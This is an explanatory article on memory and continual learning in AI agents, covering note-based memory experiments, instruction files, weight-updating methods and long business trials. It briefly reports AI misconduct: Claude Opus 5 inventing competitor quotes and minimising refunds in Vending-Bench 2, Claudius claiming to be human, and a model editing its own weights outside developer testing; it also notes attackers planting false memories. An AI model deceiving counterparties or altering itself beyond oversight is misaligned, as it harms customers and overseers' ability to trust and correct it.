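ALFWorld has no programs to copy, and records still did well there. Zhang and colleagues put short records of earlier chores into the context window, one after another, and compared the results with those of three consolidation methods. The table gives the percentage of new chores that each model completed:

| Model | No memory | All records | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
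|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

The experiment shows that an agent can do better with records of separate cases than with general lessons drawn from them. Similarly, full histories beat the more elaborate memory systems in parts of Continual Learning Bench. The records in the experiment were themselves summaries of individual jobs, so the result doesn't show that every form of compression is harmful.

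The advantage was smaller on AppWorld. Access to all the records raised the scores of three of the four models by seven to nine points and lowered Haiku's by two. Haiku did best with ACE, scoring 74% compared with 68% without memory.

When agents could keep records, delete them or write lessons, they filled the available space with records and wrote few lessons. They performed no better with only those lessons than with no memory, and turning off the lessons did not hurt their performance.

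This is good evidence for keeping raw records, at least until a model has shown that it can summarise them safely. But Zhang and colleagues accept that this can't be a permanent solution, since the records grow without limit and are hard to combine into methods for new problems. An agent could keep the raw records in an archive and check a lesson against its source when in doubt. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) takes this approach with WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the evidence behind it.

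### Wrong lessons and copied mistakes

Agents can also treat their own errors as correct and learn from them. In another run with 200 puzzles, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts along with its successes, expecting it to remove bad advice from its memory. Some of the failed programs contained a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row. GPT-5.4 treated this as a deliberate rule and invented a class of letter-like shapes that needed straightening. Two of the five entries in its final memory described this rule, which applied to none of the puzzles.

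Each failure in that run included the wrong output, so labelling mistakes evidently does not stop a model from learning them. An agent that stores its unnoticed mistakes as successes has even less protection. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Ding and colleagues warn that false information an attacker plants in one ordinary session can stay in memory and take effect much later, when a check of the current prompt would find nothing wrong.

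In the experiment with 19 puzzles, every solution was correct and the notes still became harmful, so checking the solutions would not have helped. The harness needs to test the note itself before storing it, preferably on a job that the agent didn't use to write it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* cites SkillOpt, a system that accepts a change to a stored skill only after such a test. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) similarly runs each new program-repair skill against tests before storing it.

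This works for programs, which a computer can test in seconds, but the accounts agent has no such test for a rule about insurance. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) offers an alternative that suits it better, treating a new claim as provisional and judging it by evidence from later tasks. If the manager accepts February's report, the agent becomes more confident in the rule. The agent may still act on a false rule in the meantime, and a manager who overlooks the mistake will appear to confirm the rule.

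### Old notes and notes for other jobs

The rules of the puzzles never change, so the puzzle experiments don't test the effect of stale notes. The best evidence on staleness comes from tests described earlier, such as the database task in which an old price column kept returning outdated figures. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) isolates the problem by adding stale, contradictory and distracting records to an agent's memory at known rates. In its pilot study, which used the older model GPT-4.1-mini, agents also made the opposite mistake, failing about half the time to act on the correct fact when it was in their context.

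Some experiments support deleting notes. In the puzzle stream, an agent that could add and delete notes scored 14 points higher than one that could only add them. On WebShop, removing a single AWM entry raised the success rate because it had led the agent to keep clicking through result pages instead of buying anything. However, the deleted notes were bad rather than outdated.

Knowing which old notes to delete is harder. ReMe, a system cited in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, updates or removes notes according to how useful they later turn out to be. An agent can quickly learn whether a rule it applies every day still works, but it would use a rule about an annual insurance premium only once a year, and would discover that the rule was out of date only by getting the premium wrong. Dating each note and adding a reminder to ask the manager might work better, but this is an untested suggestion.

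Irrelevant notes can make an agent worse. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 15 ScienceWorld tasks in succession and compared notes from all the tasks so far with notes from only the current one. The agent finished 203 points lower with the cumulative notes. A language model classified the notes and labelled about five times as many as overgeneralised in the cumulative memory as in the single-task memory.

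Grouping similar experiences helps. *LifeMem* (2026) varied the order of the agent's tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 44.13 when similar tasks came together and 39.63 in random order. Collecting up to five records of one kind before writing them to memory raised the random-order score to 41.64.

Whether a benchmark can detect this kind of harm depends on its sequence of tasks. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCL* that existing benchmarks do not test continual learning rigorously, and that an agent should avoid interference from irrelevant experience as well as improve. AGENTCL uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026).

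In an arbitrary sequence of tasks, memory may help an agent on some and hurt it on others, and the average will hide both effects. If the agent's success rate rises by 10 points on half the tasks and falls by 10 on the other half, the average stays the same and memory appears to have no effect. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* avoids this problem by counting gains and regressions separately.

### Instruction files for coding agents

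Many programmers give their agents a simple form of persistent memory, a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes the project and its tools. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one, and several developers of coding agents recommend using one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether files like AGENTS.md help coding agents. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. On the well-known projects, files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points. On the lesser-known ones, generated files lowered it by 2 points, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4. All three differences could be due to chance. The generated files increased costs by 20% on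 the well-known projects and 23% on the lesser-known ones, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

The current version of this study finds no significant effect of such files on success, although *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites it as evidence that they generally reduce success. The files did increase cost, because the agents followed them. They ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the tools that the files named. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise.

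Many files also contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview didn't find the relevant code any sooner. The overview mostly repeated what they could learn by exploring the project themselves. The researchers recommend limiting these files to requirements that an agent couldn't discover from the project, such as unusual conventions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of those conventions, because it counted a task as solved if the program passed its tests, which may not check whether the code follows the house style. Each of the 138 tasks also came with a detailed specification, so the agents needed less background information than they would with a brief request from a colleague. A file with the finance manager's rules might help the accounts agent much more, because those rules determine whether the books are right.

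### Is the problem memory or the way models manage it?

Most of the harm in these experiments comes from how models manage their memory. The model wrote harmless notes when it wrote up 19 solutions together, but harmful notes when it revised the same solutions one at a time. It could also sort the puzzles correctly when it was free to keep raw records, eventually storing examples of all six families, although this took 568 puzzles.

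Zhang and colleagues also tested whether long contexts alone explained the drop in accuracy. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. Optimising the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy, mainly through instructions to distrust the agent's notes.

If poor management is the cause, better models should do less damage. A further test on ARC-AGI Stream let newer models inspect, revise and delete their notes as they saw fit:

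| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and later declined. According to the paper's summary of this table, every model ended at or below its score without memory, but Sonnet ended eight points above. The size of the declines is uncertain. Choosing the highest of several scores as the peak guarantees some decline afterwards, and if each score comes from 50 puzzles, as in the study's other tests, GPT-5.5's 12-point drop amounts to six puzzles. The two models with the highest final scores lost 12 and 10 points from their peaks, while the other two lost 22 each. This is weak evidence that stronger models manage their notes better, though clearly none of the four could yet be left to manage them alone.

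Even with perfect management, some notes will go out of date as the world changes before anyone can tell the agent, and a finite store must eventually leave something out. People face both problems and still benefit from experience, so neither rules out general intelligence. The agents in these experiments struggled with something more specific, deciding what a set of cases has in common and where the resulting lesson stops applying. A larger archive gives the model more cases, but the model still has to make that decision.

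## Experiments with learning in the model's weights

The agents in the last section were poor at turning many cases into one good written rule. Training generalizes from many cases without written rules, which is how language models learned grammar. Some researchers therefore want agents to store their experience in the weights, even though new training can erase old abilities.

### Why notes may not be enough

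Engram's founders argue that storing text for a model to reread has limits, but they sell the alternative, which is to train the model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Dan Biderman says that the main problem with stored text is knowing what to look for. Jessy Lin adds that some useful connections never come from a search, as when an employee hears about a colleague's project and remembers related work that nobody asked about. Biderman also expects rereading to become expensive, because people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. He claims that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best frontier models would need 100,000, but he gives no measurements.

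Sutton argues that an agent must keep forming new concepts, which also counts against using notes as memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while training can form new ones.

Still, a frozen model with notes can improve a great deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave such an agent an external memory and feedback on its finished work. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline that searched a fixed store of text. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Its notes remained useful for a different model, so a company that changes models can keep them, while changes to the old model's weights are much harder to carry over.

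Notes also work with models whose weights the customer can't access. Engram needs that access, so Biderman finds open models easiest to work with. He doesn't want to get rid of notes, and says nobody yet knows what belongs in the weights and what should stay outside them.

### How new training erases old abilities

A model with only two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it predicts how late customers will pay their invoices:

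$$\text{days late} = w_1 \times \text{foreign} + w_2 \times \text{large}$$

Each input is 1 if the description fits the invoice and 0 if it doesn't. The company first trains the model on large foreign invoices, which customers pay two days late. Both weights start at 0 and rise together until each equals 1, at which point the model correctly predicts a two-day delay.

The company then trains the model on small foreign invoices, which customers pay three days late. The second input is 0 for these invoices, so only $w_1$ changes, rising to 3. The model is now right about small foreign invoices, but it predicts that customers will pay large foreign ones four days late. It gets the first task wrong because both tasks use $w_1$.

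The model could have handled both tasks with $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$, but training only on small invoices did not favour that solution. But if customers also pay large domestic invoices five days late, $w_2$ has to be 5, and no pair of weights fits all three cases. *Nested Learning* (2025) emphasises this second cause, describing forgetting as a natural result of compressing information into a network with limited capacity.

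Real networks have billions of weights, but size alone hasn't stopped them from forgetting. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this problem in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests larger language models may forget more.

### Replay and small sets of added weights

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If $L_{new}$ and $L_{old}$ measure the model's errors on each, the update is

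$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\nabla\left[L_{new}(\theta)+\lambda L_{old}(\theta)\right]$$

The gradient, $\nabla$, shows how the error changes with each weight, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old examples. In the invoice example, alternating between the two tasks leads the model to the correct weights, 3 and −1. The disadvantage is that a model that learns this way still needs an archive of old examples. A company that adapts another developer's model usually doesn't have the original training data.

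Replay can also help an agent learn more from each experience. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) point out that a deployed agent meets each situation only once, because it can't reset the real world and try again. Their system stores records of the agent's actions and trains on them repeatedly. On one adversarial task, changing the weights helped more with later situations than in-context learning did, and it caused less forgetting. Replay was critical to learning from so few examples.

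LoRA, the "sticky notes" method, leaves the original weights alone. It adds the product of two small matrices to a large matrix of weights $W$:

$$W' = W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a LoRA rank of 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so training changes only 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the number in $W$. The weights that LoRA adds are called an adapter, and *Transformer* compares the storage needed for one adapter to that of a short iPhone video. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA.

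An adapter makes forgetting reversible but doesn't prevent it. In the invoice example, an adapter could add 2 to $w_1$ for small invoices. The model would get large foreign invoices wrong while the adapter was on, and right again once it was removed. An agent with one adapter per task would have to select the right one each time, which is again a retrieval problem.

### Training on the job compared with keeping records

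Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is in use. Most versions train on one problem, or on a set fixed in advance, and then reset the model, so they leave no persistent memory. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far between carrying weight changes from one task to the next and keeping records of past attempts in the context window.

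The experiments used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks: 22 repairs to a software project, 21 file-handling tasks in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries to one database. The agent worked through each group in five different orders. It made 16 scored attempts at each task before learning anything from it, so the scores measure only what earlier tasks had taught it.

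One of the training methods, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. It compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

$$a_i=r_i-\bar r$$

The update makes actions from attempts with a positive $a_i$ more likely and actions from attempts with a negative $a_i$ less likely. If four of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, $a_i$ is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The changes go into a LoRA adapter that stays in place for later tasks.

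The stateless agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. With the best of four policies for keeping old records, it reached 49.4% without any training. Adding training with GRPO to that policy raised this to 51.6%. Training without the records helped less than the records did on their own. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried SDPO, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, but the results were mixed.

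This may be partly because GRPO learns nothing when all 16 attempts get the same reward. A record of a failed attempt can still contain an error message that helps on the next task.

Adding GRPO gained 2.2 points, far fewer than the 20.6 from keeping records, but it improved the average under all four record-keeping policies. With records alone, the agent looked up less information but often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. GRPO restored some of those checks without bringing back the extra lookups. This suggests that training can teach a model to use its records well. Failure to do so was one of the main weaknesses in earlier experiments.

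The result may not hold for longer periods or larger models. Weights usually change slowly, and the longest series had only 44 tasks. On the other hand, an automatic grader scored every attempt, an advantage that agents doing office work rarely have. Fallah and colleagues found the opposite result in their adversarial task, which is another reason not to conclude that any one method is better in general.

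### Titans and learning from surprise

Google Research's *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), which first appeared on the last day of 2024, combines two kinds of memory. Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use the text in its context window, handles recent material. A small neural network handles older material by storing it in its own weights, which are meant to keep changing during use while the rest of the model stays frozen.

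If $M_t$ stands for the memory network's weights after token $x_t$, the basic update is

$$S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\beta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+S_t$$

The error $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicts associations in the text. A large gradient means the new text differs from what the memory predicted, so the memory changes more. The first term carries over part of the previous change, because text that follows a surprising passage may matter even if it isn't surprising itself. Another mechanism gradually erases old material. During its original training, the model learns how strongly to update the memory and how quickly to erase old material.

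Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 0, and the next value in the text is 10. With an error of $\frac{1}{2}(M-10)^2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the memory moves to 5. If the following value is 5, there is no new surprise, but the memory still rises by 2, to 7, because $\eta=0.4$ carries over 40% of the previous change.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. One of its tests was BABILong, which requires a model to combine facts scattered through a very long text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a version trained for this test stayed above 90% accuracy at 1 million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues say the design works beyond 2 million tokens.

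*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper's results were difficult to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

These tests also measure memory within one text, which makes Titans closer to a longer context window than to persistent memory. *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of module, notes that learning typically doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared, and therefore prefers the name "test time memorization" to "test time training". A provider could save the memory between sessions, but every user would need separate memory weights. That would make it harder to process many users' requests together, which providers do to reduce costs.

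Surprise is also an imperfect guide to what an agent should remember. A misprinted invoice number may be more surprising than the manager's accounting policy, but much less useful next month.

### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning*, from the same group in November 2025, extends the idea from one module to most of the network. Some groups of weights change often and others rarely, so fast groups can absorb new material while slow ones preserve what the model already knows. In simplified form, group $k$ updates once every $C_k$ tokens:

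$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-\alpha_k\sum_{i=1}^{C_k}g_{k,i}$$

The sum includes the learning signals $g$ from all tokens since the last update. If one group updates every 100 tokens and another every 10,000, the first updates 100 times as often.

The researchers built a model called Hope that combines these groups of fast and slow weights with a version of Titans that can also change its own rules for writing to memory. They trained Hope from scratch on 100 billion tokens, at sizes up to 1.3 billion weights. They also fitted the groups to Llama 3, an existing model with 8 billion weights, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens.

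In the test closest to continual learning, the adapted Llama learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its ability in the first language after the second was introduced. With three update speeds, it nearly matched the results of learning each language alone. It also did better than in-context learning and several other methods on tests that introduced new categories one after another.

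On BABILong, a specially trained version of Hope stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs of 10 million tokens. But ordinary attention beat Hope at recalling details from shorter texts and at finding a single fact in a long one.

These results on forgetting are promising, but the test covered two languages, which is far from years of varied work. Google's tests also didn't show whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings, according to Transformer. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", noting that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, several hundred times as many as Hope. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far the work went towards solving continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

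### RPMem and memories of a user

RPMem, published in September 2026, does carry information from one session to the next. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, train an encoder that turns each session into a fixed-size block of numbers, $q_t$. A gate then combines this block with the accumulated memory $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t=z_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\odot q_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. Where $z_t$ is 0.9, RPMem keeps 90% of the old value and takes 10% of the new one. A decoder then converts $h_t$ into a LoRA adapter for the model. In the $(\theta,s)$ notation, the stored state $s$ generates temporary changes to $\theta$, so RPMem lies between notes and ordinary training.

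PERMA, a benchmark of user preferences, tests whether a model can keep track of what someone likes over many sessions. Using Qwen3-8B except where noted, the systems scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy on PERMA |
|---|---|
| RPMem | 85.52% |
| Metis-9B, a separate model with memory in its weights | 80.20% |
| Full history in the context window | 72.54% |
| Ordinary training on the same examples | 60.35% |
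| Embedding search | 55.54% |
| Mem0 | 49.82% |

Zhao, Cao and colleagues also tested RPMem with five models of 4 to 35 billion weights. They compared it with the same model given no history and given the full history. RPMem scored 5.95 to 20.41 points higher than the better of the two.

Some of this gain may not come from better memory. In the setting with noisy conversations about several subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 65.47% when given an annotated record of the user's preferences, but 80.62% with RPMem. The gate had trained on PERMA's questions and correct answers for other users, so it may have learned how to answer this kind of question as well as what to remember. Mem0 and embedding search had no such training. A gate trained on PERMA scored 38.14% on another preference benchmark, compared with 45.73% for one trained on that benchmark. But ordinary training on the same PERMA examples did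 much worse than RPMem, so access to those examples can't explain the whole gain.

After 64 sessions, RPMem took 0.043 seconds to add another, while Mem0 took 12.6 seconds. RPMem's memory stayed at about 37 megabytes. The accumulated memory can also be moved to a different model, although each new model needs its own trained decoder.

However, the adapters slightly reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks, from 71.96% to 70.13% on general knowledge, from 75.21% to 73.78% on school mathematics and from 81.70% to 77.89% on following instructions. These losses may be acceptable for a personal assistant. But PERMA tests memory about the user, and an agent that remembers a manager's preferences hasn't necessarily become better at accounting.

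### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues, described a model that changes its weights without any training. The researchers gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 its graded answers to practice maths problems and a program for reading and editing its own weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, then submit the edit or withdraw it.

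In one session, the model found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, but that 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on 20 answers of each kind, which gave a direction $u$ from the finished to the unfinished ones. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices in an early layer:

$$W\leftarrow W-0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A more effective edit, found in a later session, added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type and raised accuracy to 63.8%, 6.6 points above the original score.

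The edits mostly helped the model end its responses. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering, while the edited model finished. This is an improvement, but there is little sign that the model learned new mathematics or anything about a particular user or job.

The best edit came from a series of eight sessions, in which the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session began with the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, although Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better". The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, but three separate results would fall into ascending order by chance one time in six.

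The smaller versions failed:

| Model size | Result of editing its own weights |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Fell from 44.1% to 0% in its own tests and withdrew its edits |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% on new problems |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% with its best edit |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, because the two middle-sized models added random noise while the largest made measurements first. But the largest model also had more sessions, and shorter answers in some of them left time for more tests. It withdrew its edit in the session run under the same conditions as the other models.

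The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the outlet's automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared. It also describes an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a small model, raising the model's maths test score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely got stuck repeating itself, which suggests that this kind of editing may mainly fix repetition.

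### Who chooses the data, and who finds the fault?

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is sceptical that it will be solved soon, though some researchers expect it to be. He told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". In his view, a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing and add the lesson without overwriting old ones.

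His first objection is that people still prepare the training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) addresses part of this with SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training examples when it receives new information. According to MIT News, the model can also choose how fast to learn and how many times to go over the material. But SEAL is given the new information, whereas an agent in an office would have to notice that a manager's passing remark was worth learning from. Lin, from Engram, acknowledges that feedback at work is often ambiguous and that it can be hard to say what makes a result good.

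Liu also points out that researchers have to plan carefully which parts of a model change and when. RPMem learns some of this through its gate, and the self-editing model chose which layer to change. Both had correct answers to learn from or test against, which a deployed agent often lacks.

His third objection, about control, is that when several parts of a system learn at once, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". Fan and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can find a fault in weights. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which then solved no problems. The original model found the damaged matrix and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. It also changed 19 undamaged matrices, and the copy would have reached 55.0% without those changes. However, the damage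 was conspicuous because one weight was 1,397 times the size of the matrix's median, and a false rule about insurance would not produce such an outlier.

Even if an agent learned only useful things, its developers would have to test it again. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said machine-learning students learn that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". If a model keeps learning after release, she said, its earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

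Once a model's weights are updated, the customer is using a model that the developer hasn't tested. RPMem shows that even a seemingly harmless update can have unintended effects, since storing a user's preferences also made the model worse at following instructions. New notes can change an agent's behaviour too, but deleting them restores the agent that the developer tested. A developer could also save and restore old weights, but would first have to notice that something had gone wrong. If every customer had a separate model that was always learning, as Engram's founders hope, somebody would have to check thousands of models repeatedly.

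Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate each self-edited model for safety and approve it before use. Their experiments measured only whether the models' answers were correct and whether the models finished them.

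## Long trials and company reports of agents with memory

Most agents in commercial use have frozen weights and store what they learn as notes. In the experiments described so far, agents relied on their notes for a few hundred jobs at most. Other agents have kept notes through months of simulated or real business, and companies that sell memory features have published figures from their customers.

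### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, built one of the first long trials, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers online, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages, which usually covered several months of trading.

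The model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it had three stores with no size limit: a scratchpad, a set of labelled entries and a database it could search by similarity of meaning. These stores lasted for only one run. But the early weeks dropped out of the context window as the run went on, so the agent had to save any information from them that it would need later, as it would between sessions.

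Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, while a person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because the agent assumed that goods would be there on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, when they might arrive in the afternoon. After failing to restock the machine, the agent looked for a more serious explanation instead of checking again later. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

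### Did the agents fail because they forgot?

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size with GPT-4o mini, giving it the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more context did worse, though they should have done better if lost information were the main problem. Agents in all three settings used their note-taking tools about equally often, although those with less context needed them more. The test used one weak model and five runs per setting, so it provides little evidence about today's agents.

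Backlund and Petersson also compared the day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its context window became full:

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
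| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. But the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose row may come from a single run because its average and worst results are identical. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full windows cause failure, because a model that uses few messages per day will reach a later date before its window fills or it breaks down.

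The order of events is more useful. Seven of the nine failed only after the window was full, and Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days after its window filled. This timing is compatible with the models failing because they had lost old information. It counts against confusion from long inputs, which should have caused failures while the window was still filling up.

The records of individual runs are better evidence against forgetting as the cause of failure. Sonnet's context window held roughly 50 days of history, so a supplier's email from a few days earlier should normally still have been there. The agent misread the email rather than losing it. Sonnet also wrote long summaries in its scratchpad every day but never read them, so a bigger archive would not have helped.

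### Vending-Bench 2

These models are long out of date, and Andon Labs has replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each run lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and are scored on their bank balance at the end.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored $8,017 and Gemini 3 $5,478, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline. But a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch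 AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The note-taking tools are part of the benchmark, so the rise in scores comes from better models rather than better memory tools. This is some evidence against the second claim, that missing memory is the main limit on agents. It isn't decisive, because newer models may score higher partly by using the same tools better, and the leaderboard compares models rather than memory systems.

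Ruthless behavior can also raise a model's score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers, and that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds in the competitive version of the test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. A difference of a few thousand dollars may therefore have nothing to do with how well a model keeps track of its business.

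### What Claude wrote down while playing Pokémon

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examined what Anthropic's models save to memory. One test used the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player explores a map and earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Claude could write notes in a folder and read them later.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the notes two Claude models kept while playing a game. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge. It often opened a new file for each battle, object and character. The game kept changing, so the notes soon went out of date, and at one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026,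 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or position, which it could read from the screen.

Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the comparison can't show how much its notes contributed. And the comparison rests on a single game for each model, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Still, the pattern fits the earlier finding that instruction files help coding agents most when they leave out what the agents can discover for themselves.

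A second Pokémon test came closer to a controlled comparison. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from its western entrance to its eastern exit. It used a building by the entrance as a landmark but wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it treated the cave as already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side.

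The researchers then had Claude review the same folder against a word-for-word log of the session, a process Anthropic calls dreaming. Claude found the error and corrected the note. With the corrected folder, it went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

The two runs started from the same folder, so the correction is the most likely reason for the difference, although with only one run of each, it could also be chance. The false note did hurt the agent's performance a great deal here. The agent could fix it only because the harness had kept the original log to check the summary against.

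### A real shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs also runs businesses outside the simulator. The first was a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent running the machine, Claudius, initially lost money, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

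In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run it. Luna, which uses Claude models, chooses the goods, sets the prices, and hires and schedules the human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and using the AI had cost about the same amount.

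After the shop opened, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna let this continue for months. Staff at Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

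The policy was already in storage, but Luna did not look for it until somebody suggested doing so. The accounts agent could have the same problem with the insurance premium. A harness can avoid this by loading notes automatically, but then it has to choose which ones. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a test on recurring puzzles in which the system loaded six notes before seeing each puzzle. It loaded the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was in storage.

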